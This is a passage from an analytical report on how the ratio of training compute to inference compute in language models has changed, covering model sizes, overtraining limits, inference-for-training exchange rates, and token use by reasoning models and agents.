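| K2-Horizon 375B | 2026 | 375 billion | 23 billion | 15.1 trillion | 660 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.5 × 10¹³ |

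From GPT-3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, training compute rose 31-fold while active parameters fell by almost three quarters, so the per-token ratio rose 110-fold. Most of the increase had happened by 2024, when Llama 3 had 50 times GPT-3's ratio. The later models in the table have 1 to 2.4 times Llama 3's ratio. Their developers all trained on 15 to 36 trillion tokens, whatever the size of the model.

### Did the leading models shrink?

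Companies that sell access to their best models seldom disclose the models' sizes. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an article for Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) inferred the sizes from prices and speeds, since a larger model takes longer to produce each token and occupies more chips. The original GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens. Its successor, GPT-4 Turbo, cost $30 and produced at most about 55 tokens a second. By November 2024, GPT-4o cost $10 and produced 100 to 150 tokens a second.

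Erdil then used a model of inference costs to estimate the possible speeds and prices of GPT-4, and of scaled-down versions of it, on chips rented at $3 an hour. GPT-4o seemed to be about an eighth the size of GPT-4. Assuming GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, GPT-4o had around 200 billion, though this estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower and more expensive, at about 60 tokens a second and $15 per million output tokens, and Erdil guessed that it had 400 billion parameters. If the growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had continued, the leading models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by then.

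The estimates for individual models are uncertain, because a company can also lower its price by accepting a thinner margin or make a model faster with better software. The general conclusion is more certain, because open-weight models support it. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion, both scored higher than the original GPT-4 across a range of benchmarks.

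Erdil attributed the decline in model size to distillation, a surge in demand after ChatGPT that made overtraining worthwhile, and developers' switch from the Kaplan et al. scaling law to the Hoffmann et al. one. Reasoning models added another reason to keep models small, because a model that writes ten hidden tokens for each one the user sees needs to write quickly. Developers could also use more compute to generate better training text without making the model larger.

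The change of scaling law could happen only once, and Erdil did not expect demand to keep jumping as it had in 2023. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that model sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years.

### The return of very large models

Growth resumed unevenly. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which had much more pre-training than GPT-4, and many people found it disappointing. GPT-5 followed that summer with less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. The news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributed this mainly to a shortage of chips and to reinforcement learning, which for a time produced similar gains with far less compute. In that article, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of OpenAI's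 roughly 500,000 chips, and he did not expect one before 2027.

Among open-weight models, the decline in model size had reversed by mid-2026. In *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI announced a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, up from 1 trillion for Kimi K2 a year earlier. Active parameters rose from 32 billion to 104 billion, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. In August, Alibaba released the weights of a Qwen3.8 model with 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active, according to NVIDIA's *GB300 NVL72* page. Both models have more total parameters than Erdil's figure for GPT-4, but they use fewer per token than GPT-3 did.

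The leading closed models have probably grown even more, but the evidence is indirect. Nesov infers their size from hardware limits, since a model's parameters have to fit in the fast memory of linked groups of chips, and a model spread over too many groups becomes too slow. Given the equipment available in 2026, Nesov estimates that the largest models have about 10 trillion parameters, of which 1.3 trillion are active, and took 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to pre-train. Nesov suggests Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 as an example, though Anthropic has not published its size.

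If those numbers are right, such a model needs 2.6 × 10¹² FLOP per token, more than seven times as much as GPT-3. It would also have trained on about 170 trillion tokens, which gives a per-token ratio of 5 × 10¹⁴, five times the highest in the table. *Hyper Scaling AI Large Language Models* (2026), a blog post, reports that Elon Musk said in April that xAI was training models of 6 and 10 trillion parameters. This adds some support, but plans for training runs are weaker evidence than released models.

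The consultancy Omdia, by contrast, estimates that the parameter counts of frontier models have grown only about 5% a year since 2021, according to BizTechReports' *Frontier AI Model Growth Slows as Small Models Scale Up* (2026). Parameter counts could have fallen and recovered over that period, but such a low average is hard to reconcile with models of 10 trillion parameters unless very few are that large.

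Developers have good reasons to make their largest models bigger again. Newer chips make a model of a given size cheaper to serve. Erdil also argued that larger models gain more from long reasoning, while small ones may lose track of the problem. The calculation by Sardana and colleagues misses this effect because it treats the number of tokens used as fixed. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) argue more generally in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* that treating model size, training data and inference tokens separately can overlook more efficient combinations.

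The model size needed for a given quality is still falling. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a model with at most 16 billion active parameters performs about as well as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 49 billion and came out months earlier. DeepSeek ran the comparison itself, on the models before any post-training, and attributes much of the improvement to better training data.

### Limits to overtraining

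The further developers shrink a model, the more training compute it needs to reach the same loss. In the worked example, a model with 13.6 billion parameters needed 2.8 times as much text as one with 30 billion. By the same formula, a model with 5 billion would need about 100 trillion tokens and eleven times the training compute of the 30-billion-parameter model. Below about 2.9 billion parameters, no amount of text would be enough, because the loss added by having too few parameters would alone exceed what the target allows. Better data and distillation can move these limits but not remove them.

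Developers are also running short of text. The K2-Horizon team generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pre-training. Nesov expects the largest models of 2028 to need about 4.5 times as much text as is available, and those of 2031 about 15 times. Developers could cover part of the gap by training on the same text four or five times, and the rest by making the model larger than they otherwise would. In Nesov's projection for 2031, that means four passes over the data and a model four times as large. The model would then process about a quarter as many training tokens as with unlimited text, and its per-token ratio would also be about a quarter as high.

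*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compares mixture-of-experts models with dense models at sizes from 80 million to 1 billion active parameters. It finds that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data, learning the particular examples at the expense of general patterns. If that holds for models a thousand times larger, a shortage of text would push developers back towards using more parameters on each token.

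## How far can inference compute replace training compute?

Developers can get better answers by training a better model or by having an existing model do more work on each question, and each method can partly replace the other. A model trained with a tenth as much compute as another can often match it by using somewhat more than ten times as much inference compute per task, but only within limits, and on some tasks not at all. Each such substitution reduces training compute and raises inference compute, and both changes lower the per-task ratio of training to inference compute.

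### Equal-performance curves

Researchers plot training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per task on the vertical axis, both in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Each point is a model run at a given level of effort, and each has a score. An equal-performance curve joins the points with the same score. It slopes downwards because a model trained with more compute needs less inference compute to reach that score. The steepness of the curve is the exchange rate, the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute that replace one order of magnitude of training compute. At an exchange rate of 1.2, a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 16 times as much inference compute to reach the same score, so its ratio of training compute to inference compute per task is about 160 times lower.

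Training and inference compute can replace each other only over part of each curve. The curve turns vertical towards the top, because a poorly trained model gains almost nothing from more inference. It flattens towards the right, because even a very well-trained model needs some minimum amount of inference. Villalobos and Atkinson counted an exchange as efficient while the marginal rate was better than six to one, and measured how many orders of magnitude of each kind of compute fell within that range.

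Comparisons also have to hold the task fixed. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an AI system may use more compute simply because it is doing a bigger job. The post suggests measuring the system's cost as a fraction of the cost of having a person do the same job. If that fraction stays level as the jobs get longer, the extra inference compute is not replacing training compute.

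### The board game Hex

The cleanest measurement comes from Hex, a board game won by the first player to connect their own two sides of the board with pieces. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, chose Hex because a larger board makes the game harder without changing the rules. Jones used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest network had one layer of one neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training and played them against one another to give each a chess-style Elo rating, with perfect play set at zero.

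During training, every move used a search of 64 positions. Jones took snapshots trained on the 9×9 board and varied the search during play from 1 position to 512. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the compute needed during play by a factor of about 15, until the search reached its minimum of one position. In orders of magnitude, this is an exchange rate of 1.18.

The result surprised Jones because a small amount of compute replaces a much larger amount. One move takes a minute fraction of the compute used in training, so multiplying it by 15 adds little, yet this makes up for cutting training compute by nine tenths. Jones's explanation is that search during play only has to improve the choice in one position, while training has to improve it across all the positions that might arise.

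The Hex experiments show that a smooth exchange is possible, but they are weak evidence for the rate in language models, because their largest training run used only about 10¹⁷ FLOP, three million times less than GPT-3's. The rate also varied within Hex. When Villalobos and Atkinson replicated and extended the experiment, weak players needed 1.6 orders of magnitude more inference compute to save one order of magnitude of training compute. Strong players needed 1.1 orders of magnitude more to save 1.6, or about 0.7 for each one saved. Larger networks alone stopped improving about 500 Elo points short of perfect play, and only more search could close that gap.

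### Techniques compared

Villalobos and Atkinson examined tree search and three other techniques, one of which they measured in two versions. The table shows the widest range, in orders of magnitude, over which each one could efficiently trade training compute against inference compute.

| Technique | Tested on | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute | Average exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
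| Changing model size against data | Language | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Tree search | Hex | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Pruning | Images | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | Programming | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Repeated sampling, costly checking | Programming | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |

The figures for model size come from the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, not from new experiments. If C is training compute and F is inference compute per token, then the number of parameters is F/2 and the number of training tokens is C/3F. Substituting these into the formula gives:

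L = E + A/(F/2)^α + B/(C/3F)^β

A compute-optimal model already uses the least training compute for its quality, so a developer can use this tradeoff to reduce inference compute, by overtraining a smaller model, but not to reduce training compute.

Pruning also reduces inference compute but increases training compute. The developer trains a network, deletes the 20% of parameters closest to zero, resets the rest to their starting values, trains again, and repeats. Each round takes less compute than the last because the network has shrunk, so reducing it to a tenth of its original parameters takes about ten rounds but only 4.5 times the original training compute. At the largest size tested, this cut inference compute tenfold with no loss of performance. Larger networks could be pruned further, but Villalobos and Atkinson suspected that these networks were too big for their data, and did not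 expect the same pattern in generative models.

Repeated sampling can replace more training compute than any other technique. The data for this came from AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, which writes many candidate programs for each problem. If automatic tests can check every candidate, one correct program among thousands is enough. If the system may submit only ten, it has to choose them with an imperfect filter, and beyond some point extra candidates do not help. The second case is much closer to ordinary use, where a person wants one answer and cannot check a thousand.

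The range of six orders of magnitude is also the least certain number in the table. Villalobos and Atkinson got it by extending their fitted curve over twice the range of the data. Results from Minerva, a model for mathematics, levelled off with more samples even when any correct sample counted as a success, and Villalobos and Atkinson thought AlphaCode's results might do the same. They were also unsure whether the range for answers that are hard to check stays the same as models grow, since the data covered few orders of magnitude. They found too little data to give a figure for chain of thought, in which a model writes out its working.

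Combining techniques that work through the same mechanism saves less than the sum of their separate ranges would suggest. Overtraining and pruning both remove parameters that a model could do without, so using one leaves less to gain from the other. Tree search and repeated sampling also overlap, because both query the model many times. Changing the model's size and searching more work through different mechanisms, and in Hex their combined range was close to the sum of the two. Villalobos and Atkinson considered this a special case and expected combinations to save two or three orders of magnitude at most, unless answers were easy to check.

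By one estimate, using one or two orders of magnitude more inference compute would save about one order of magnitude of training compute on most language tasks. For tasks that involve sequential reasoning or can be split into easier parts, the expected saving was about two orders of magnitude, in exchange for two or three orders of magnitude more inference compute. Two orders of magnitude is roughly the difference in training compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

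### Easy and hard questions

In August 2024, shortly before the first reasoning models, Snell, Lee and colleagues directly tested whether inference compute could replace training compute in a language model, in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*. They gave 500 high-school competition mathematics problems to a version of Google's PaLM 2, and sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. The model could use extra compute either to write many solutions, while a verifier model scored the individual steps to guide the search, or to revise its own answer repeatedly.

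Revision worked best on easy problems, where the first attempt was usually close. Harder problems needed a mixture of revisions and fresh starts. Choosing the mixture by difficulty gave better results than taking the best of many independent attempts, with as little as a quarter of the compute. However, when revising, the model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so it still needed a verifier or a vote to choose among the versions.

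Snell and colleagues then compared this model with one about 14 times larger that answered each question once. Training both on the same amount of text makes the larger one M = 14 times as expensive to train and to run. For the total compute to come out equal, the smaller model can multiply its inference compute by:

M + 3(M − 1)/R

R is the number of tokens the model generates over its life divided by the number of training tokens. If R is small, the compute saved in training is divided among few answers, so each answer gets a large share.

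| R | Extra inference the smaller model can use |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

On easy problems, the smaller model generally did better than the larger one, even when it could use only 16 times as much inference compute. The larger model had taken 14 times as much compute to train, so the exchange rate on these problems was about 1 or better. On harder problems, the larger model did better when R was high. On the hardest problems, extra inference compute barely helped at any budget.

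The comparison favored the smaller model in some ways. The larger model had no verifier and no second attempt, and the count left out the compute used to rate the problems' difficulty. All of the larger model's extra training compute also went into more parameters, though some could have gone into more text. The division between easy and hard problems has held up better than the specific numbers, which come from a model that needed special training before it could revise its work.

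### Evidence from reasoning models

Reasoning models made it normal for a model to work through a problem at length when answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pre-training compute to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on tests of science and mathematics. That figure combines the effects of longer answers and of the extra training that taught the model to use them, so it does not by itself give the rate at which inference compute can replace training compute.

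*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) uses a broader dataset. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it during a fellowship with the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The team has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The ban would achieve less if developers could use inference to make up for the missing training. The dataset matches scores and token counts published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The main analysis covers four benchmarks, divides the runs into eight bands by tokens used, and averages the ten best scores in each band.

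In every half-year period, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens. Newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens, and on most benchmarks the best score came at a larger token count than before. The gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend. The plateaus suggest that individual models had reached their limits but do not prove it, because different models make up different parts of each curve. A flat stretch may reflect models that use many tokens but are not very capable. The data also exclude repeated sampling.

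To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens over the benchmark, while those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million, or 14.4 times as many. This is a difference of 1.16 orders of magnitude, almost exactly Jones's rate for Hex. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which is an arithmetic error.

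Even 1.16 probably overstates the extra compute, because it counts tokens, and a token from a smaller model takes less compute. How much less depends on where the tenfold difference in training came from:

| How the model with less training differs | Extra tokens | Extra inference compute | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size, a tenth of the text | 14.4 times | 14.4 times | 1.16 |
| Size and text both 3.2 times smaller | 14.4 times | 4.6 times | 0.66 |
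| A tenth of the size, same text | 14.4 times | 1.4 times | 0.16 |

The middle row follows the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. Developers have recently tended to train models of very different sizes on similar amounts of text, which would put the true rate between the middle and bottom rows. Inference would then be a better substitute for training than Villalobos and Atkinson expected. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on one score on one benchmark. The training compute of most closed models is also estimated, and the two groups of models differ in age, data and reinforcement learning.

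OpenAI's two gpt-oss models allow a more controlled comparison. They were released on the same day and have similar numbers of active parameters, 3.6 billion and 5.1 billion, but the larger took nine times as much compute to train. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a difficult test of scientific programming, the same proportional increase in tokens raised its score about five times as much as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, which is easier, the smaller model gained more. Larger models generally gained more on benchmarks that were harder or involved longer tasks. One passage of Ruiloba Portilla's analysis suggests that inference replaces training best on such tasks, but these results suggest the opposite. If the model with more training gains more from the same increase in tokens, the other cannot catch up by using more tokens. The gains were measured at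 only two settings per model, so the finding about which model gained more is more credible than the exact ratios.

Extra inference remains useful up to much larger budgets on long agent tasks than on examination questions, where gains level off early. The UK's AI Security Institute gave models up to 50 million tokens for cybersecurity tasks, and about 8% of the tasks were solved only after the budget rose above 10 million. Newer models kept improving at budgets where older ones gained little. Success in software engineering rose by about 25% between one million and ten million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*.

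*Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of reasoning by having one large model answer every prompt twice, with and without reasoning. Small models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, were then trained on one set of answers or the other. On open-ended mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model trained to reason scored 55.4%, ahead of a 14-billion-parameter model trained without reasoning at 53.6%. Answers with reasoning were about seven times as long here, so the smaller model used roughly one and a half times as much inference compute. But on multiple-choice questions about code, a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model needed ten times the inference compute of a 7-billion-parameter model without reasoning to get a similar score.

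Assuming all these models were pre-trained on the same amount of text, the exchange rate was about 0.3 on the open-ended mathematics and 2.7 on the multiple-choice code. On most of the 18 benchmarks, running a larger plain model was the best use of a given amount of inference compute, or close to it. Reasoning did better only on open-ended tasks and in models with at least 7 billion parameters. Small models used much of their inference compute on wrong answers, which were one and a half to two times as long as right ones.

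Running a model's layers more than once on each token, called looping, is another way to use more inference compute, but so far it has not worked well. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) tested it on a model with 0.8 billion parameters. After 5 billion tokens of further training, an ordinary copy would have needed 18% more text to match the looped one. But looping added 16% to the compute for every token, so it saved almost no training compute, and the looped model still needs the extra 16% whenever it is used.

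These comparisons mostly concern pre-training. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* uses charts published by OpenAI to estimate how compute for reinforcement learning trades off against inference compute. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%. A 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase. A 10-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute was therefore worth a roughly 3-fold increase in inference compute. Epoch AI objected that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes and that better algorithms can change the slope of the reinforcement learning curve. In one comparison, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one, though at much smaller scales.

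Ord also estimates that matching the gain from one generation of GPT models through reinforcement learning alone would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute. This assumes that a 100-fold increase in ordinary training is worth a 1,000-fold increase in inference, a figure Ord attributes to Jones and Epoch AI. That figure is at the top of Villalobos and Atkinson's range, but Jones's own rate gives only 225 (15 × 15). Using 225 lowers Ord's estimate from a million to about 50,000, which is still far out of proportion to the gain.

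### Why checking matters

Inference replaces training most effectively when a model sometimes finds the right answer and something can recognise it cheaply. Suppose a model solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts. The chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give more than 99%. Repeated attempts work well for programs that can be tested and proofs that a computer can verify, because correct answers can be identified automatically. If the chance of success on each attempt is zero, more attempts don't help. The problems in a benchmark vary in difficulty, so the first extra attempts solve the easier ones and later attempts bring smaller gains.

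*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) built this into a scaling law by adding a term to the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. The term, G/k^γ, shrinks as the number of attempts, k, grows. The paper fixed the inference budget at 2Nk, where N is the number of parameters, so smaller models could make more attempts. With the compute Chinchilla uses on one token, a model with 1 billion parameters gets 70 attempts. The law was fitted to 106 models with up to 901 million parameters, and it favoured much smaller models and much longer training than the compute-optimal rule does. Roberts and colleagues trained some models this way, and they outperformed the compute-optimal ones. But the tasks were simple, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right, which assumes a perfect checker.

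A developer who lacks a perfect checker can train another model to check answers. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters, searching under the guidance of a verifier, beat one with 405 billion on a set of 500 mathematics problems. The best way to search depended heavily on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) generated over 30 billion tokens with eight open models for *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, and also found that no method was always best. A large gain on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how much training compute inference can replace on another.

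Extra inference can increase error when the judge choosing among answers is poor. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) analysed a simplified mathematical model in which a judge picks among k answers. With a perfect judge, the error falls in proportion to 1/k², so doubling the number of answers cuts it to a quarter. If the judge's standards are far enough from the truth, the error falls at first and then rises, because a larger pool contains more answers that the judge overrates. In experiments on school mathematics, with one language model judging another, performance also peaked at a certain number of answers. In the theory, the advantage of inference over further training shrank as the task became harder.

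Checking cannot supply knowledge or skills that a model never acquired. Villalobos and Atkinson's general estimate excludes tasks that depend on particular facts or very specific abilities, such as knowing which words rhyme. According to Epoch AI, reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks that no amount of inference had made possible before. Many of those tasks require long sequences of steps, so the additional training increased inference instead of replacing it.

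## Have reasoning models and agents reversed the trend?

Reasoning models and agents have reversed the trend when inference compute is measured per task, but not when it is measured per token. The ratio of training compute to the compute needed to process one token is still enormous and has continued to rise slowly. But the hardest tasks now take so many tokens that the ratio of training compute to the inference compute for one such task has dropped steeply.

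### How reasoning models work

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Developers make such models by pre-training a base model, then using reinforcement learning to favour chains of thought (written-out working) that lead to correct answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 learned in this way to correct its own mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when one was failing.

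The model also writes a chain of thought whenever someone uses it. OpenAI shows users only a summary, but each hidden token takes as much compute as a visible one.

OpenAI published two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition, one plotted against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used to answer. Accuracy rose in a nearly straight line on both charts, but the compute axes are logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size took several times as much compute as the one before.

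Repeated attempts raised the score further. On the 2024 competition, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, 83% with the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring model chose among 1,000. The increase from 74% to 93% therefore took about 1,000 times as many tokens. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, solved 12% of the problems.

A straight line on a logarithmic chart reveals little about how well a model uses its compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that brute force (trying again and again) produces a similar line over the range where most of the gains occur. It guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but OpenAI's charts cannot show by how much.

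### Growth in tokens per task

Few measurements track tokens per task over many years. Ord estimates in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that tokens generated per task grew about 100,000-fold in seven years, or roughly fivefold a year. The estimate runs from GPT-2 to the late-2025 models that had been measured on software tasks by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. Over a slightly shorter period, from GPT-3 to Qwen3, training data grew only 120-fold. If Ord's figure is right, the per-task ratio fell by a factor of several hundred. But Ord does not show how the figure was calculated, and the tasks themselves grew from a few seconds of human work to a few hours.

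Agents account for much of the recent growth. An agent reads the task, then repeatedly runs a command or opens a file, reads the result, and decides what to do next. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models on 500 real software problems, four times each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical conversation about code, and about 3,500 times as many as a single reasoning question about code.

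Most of those tokens were input, because the model receives the whole history again in every round. Suppose an agent works for 50 rounds and each adds 2,000 tokens. The history grows to only 100,000 tokens, but the model receives 2.55 million tokens of input over the task. If the system keeps its intermediate results between rounds, it doesn't have to process the old tokens again, though it still has to relate each new token to them. Token counts for agents can therefore overstate compute by several times.

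Agents also waste some of their tokens. When Bai and colleagues compared repeated runs on the same problem, accuracy levelled off at moderate cost, and agents in the most expensive runs often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. GPT-5 used over 1.5 million fewer tokens per problem than Kimi K2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Using several agents takes still more tokens. Anthropic's multi-agent research tool uses 3.75 times as many as a single agent and 15 times as many as a simple chat, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*.

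Longer tasks need more tokens even when agents work efficiently. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded the fewest tokens any tested agent needed for each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. The minimum was generally higher for tasks that would take a person longer, though it varied widely. The Decoder reported that one of AISI's simulated cyberattacks takes an expert about 20 hours, and that no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports an average of 27.2 million tokens per run on SWE-Marathon, a set of long software tasks.

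In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models benefit from larger token budgets than testers usually allow. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic extra tokens on five benchmarks, let them submit answers repeatedly, and counted a problem as solved if any submission was right. On HealthBench, which gives partial credit, they counted the best submission's score.

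| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit (tokens per task) | Limit tested | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
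| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The usual limits for software tasks were already high enough to capture most of the gain, but on difficult mathematics and expert questions, models could still benefit from much higher limits. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, so it is imprecise. In half the runs, the testers told the model whether each submission was right, which ordinary users often cannot do. Without that help, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 8.3 points.

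### The ratio for one task

A model trained on 30 trillion tokens, a typical number for recent open-weight models, has a per-token ratio of 3D, or 9 × 10¹³. Its per-task ratio depends on the length of the task.

| Task | Tokens | Per-task ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 1,000 | 9 × 10¹⁰ |
| Agent task | 1 million | 9 × 10⁷ |
| Average SWE-Marathon run | 27.2 million | 3.3 × 10⁶ |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run | 130 billion | 690 |

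The last row is from September 2026, when OpenAI's agents solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. They proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down and produce infinite speeds. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the effort began. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. If all 10,000 worked the whole time, each averaged about 41 tokens a second.

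The figure of 690 is rough because OpenAI has not disclosed how much text it trained the model on. With 170 trillion tokens, Nesov's estimate for the largest models of 2026, the ratio would be about 3,900. The published count also leaves out everything the agents read, including messages from other agents and the results of their programs. Counting this would lower the ratio.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". This fits a calculation by the software developer Simon Willison, who priced the agents' tokens at the public rate for GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model. The roughly 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems they attempted would have cost $15 million, and those for Navier–Stokes alone $6.5 million.

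The newer model's per-token ratio is 100 times GPT-3's. If tasks had stayed at 1,000 tokens, the per-task ratio would also have risen 100-fold, from 900 million for GPT-3 to 90 billion. For a million-token agent task, however, the newer model's ratio is 90 million, a tenth of GPT-3's ratio for a 1,000-token exchange. The per-task ratio rises only if training data grows faster than the number of tokens per task.

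### Ord's case that inference explains most of the gains

Reinforcement learning could have improved reasoning models by making them better at using each token or by letting them use more tokens. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate these two effects by comparing Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with an October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which it was probably built from.

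Ord plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it used and drew a line through the points. The line at the older model's token count shows what the reasoning model would have scored with answers of the same length. Ord credited the difference between that score and the older model's actual score to reinforcement learning, and the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
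|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, a set of competition problems, the reasoning model's longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's. Epoch AI had earlier attributed roughly half of the gains from reasoning to training and half to inference, treating the reasoning model's score with reasoning switched off as the contribution of training. Ord objects that even in that mode the model wrote about twice as much as its predecessor, so some of the gain that Epoch AI credited to training came from extra inference.

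The comparison does not isolate reinforcement learning, because Anthropic may also have changed the base model or other parts of the training. Ord notes that improvements to the base model would make reinforcement learning look more effective than it was, and so would strengthen the conclusion. Differences in how the models were tested could bias the result in either direction. A bigger weakness is that the analysis covers only one pair of models from one company, on three tests of mathematics and science, subjects in which longer reasoning helps an unusual amount.

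The percentages also depend on the order of the calculation. Ord first adds reinforcement learning at a fixed answer length and then adds tokens. If the older model had received 30 times as many tokens first, it might have gained very little, because it had not learned to use them. The calculation would then attribute most of the improvement to reinforcement learning. Ord recognises that the training made the longer answers useful. The results are good evidence that users must pay for more tokens to get most of the improvement, but they do not show that extra tokens would have produced it without the training.

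### Ord's estimates for reinforcement learning

The o1 charts suggest that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises scores only as much as a threefold increase in inference compute. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* also checks this estimate against later models. Over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute, from early in o1's training to the end of o3's, accuracy on a version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88%, close to the 60-point gain that the o1 chart implies. OpenAI's o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and could match o1's scores with about a third as many tokens.

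GPT-5 likewise needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two benchmarks. Ord thinks this would be consistent with a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but OpenAI has not published how much it used, so the comparison adds little independent support.

These returns were worthwhile while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training. In Ord's illustration, o1's reinforcement learning took 1% as much compute as its pre-training, and o3's took 10%. The increase raised total training compute by only 9% but cut the tokens needed for a given score by two thirds. For a company with many users, the reduction in inference compute far outweighs the added training compute. The change also roughly triples the ratio of training compute to inference compute for a task of fixed difficulty. But once reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase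 in it multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

The trade-off between reinforcement learning and inference applies only to models that have already learned to reason, and only within the range that OpenAI tested. Taken literally, it would let a developer skip a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning by running the earlier model for 100 times as long. But a model without that training may not be able to use such a long chain of thought.

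### Larger tasks and greater effort

Tokens per task can also grow because agents are taking on larger tasks. To account for this, Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* compares an agent's cost with the cost of a person doing the same task.

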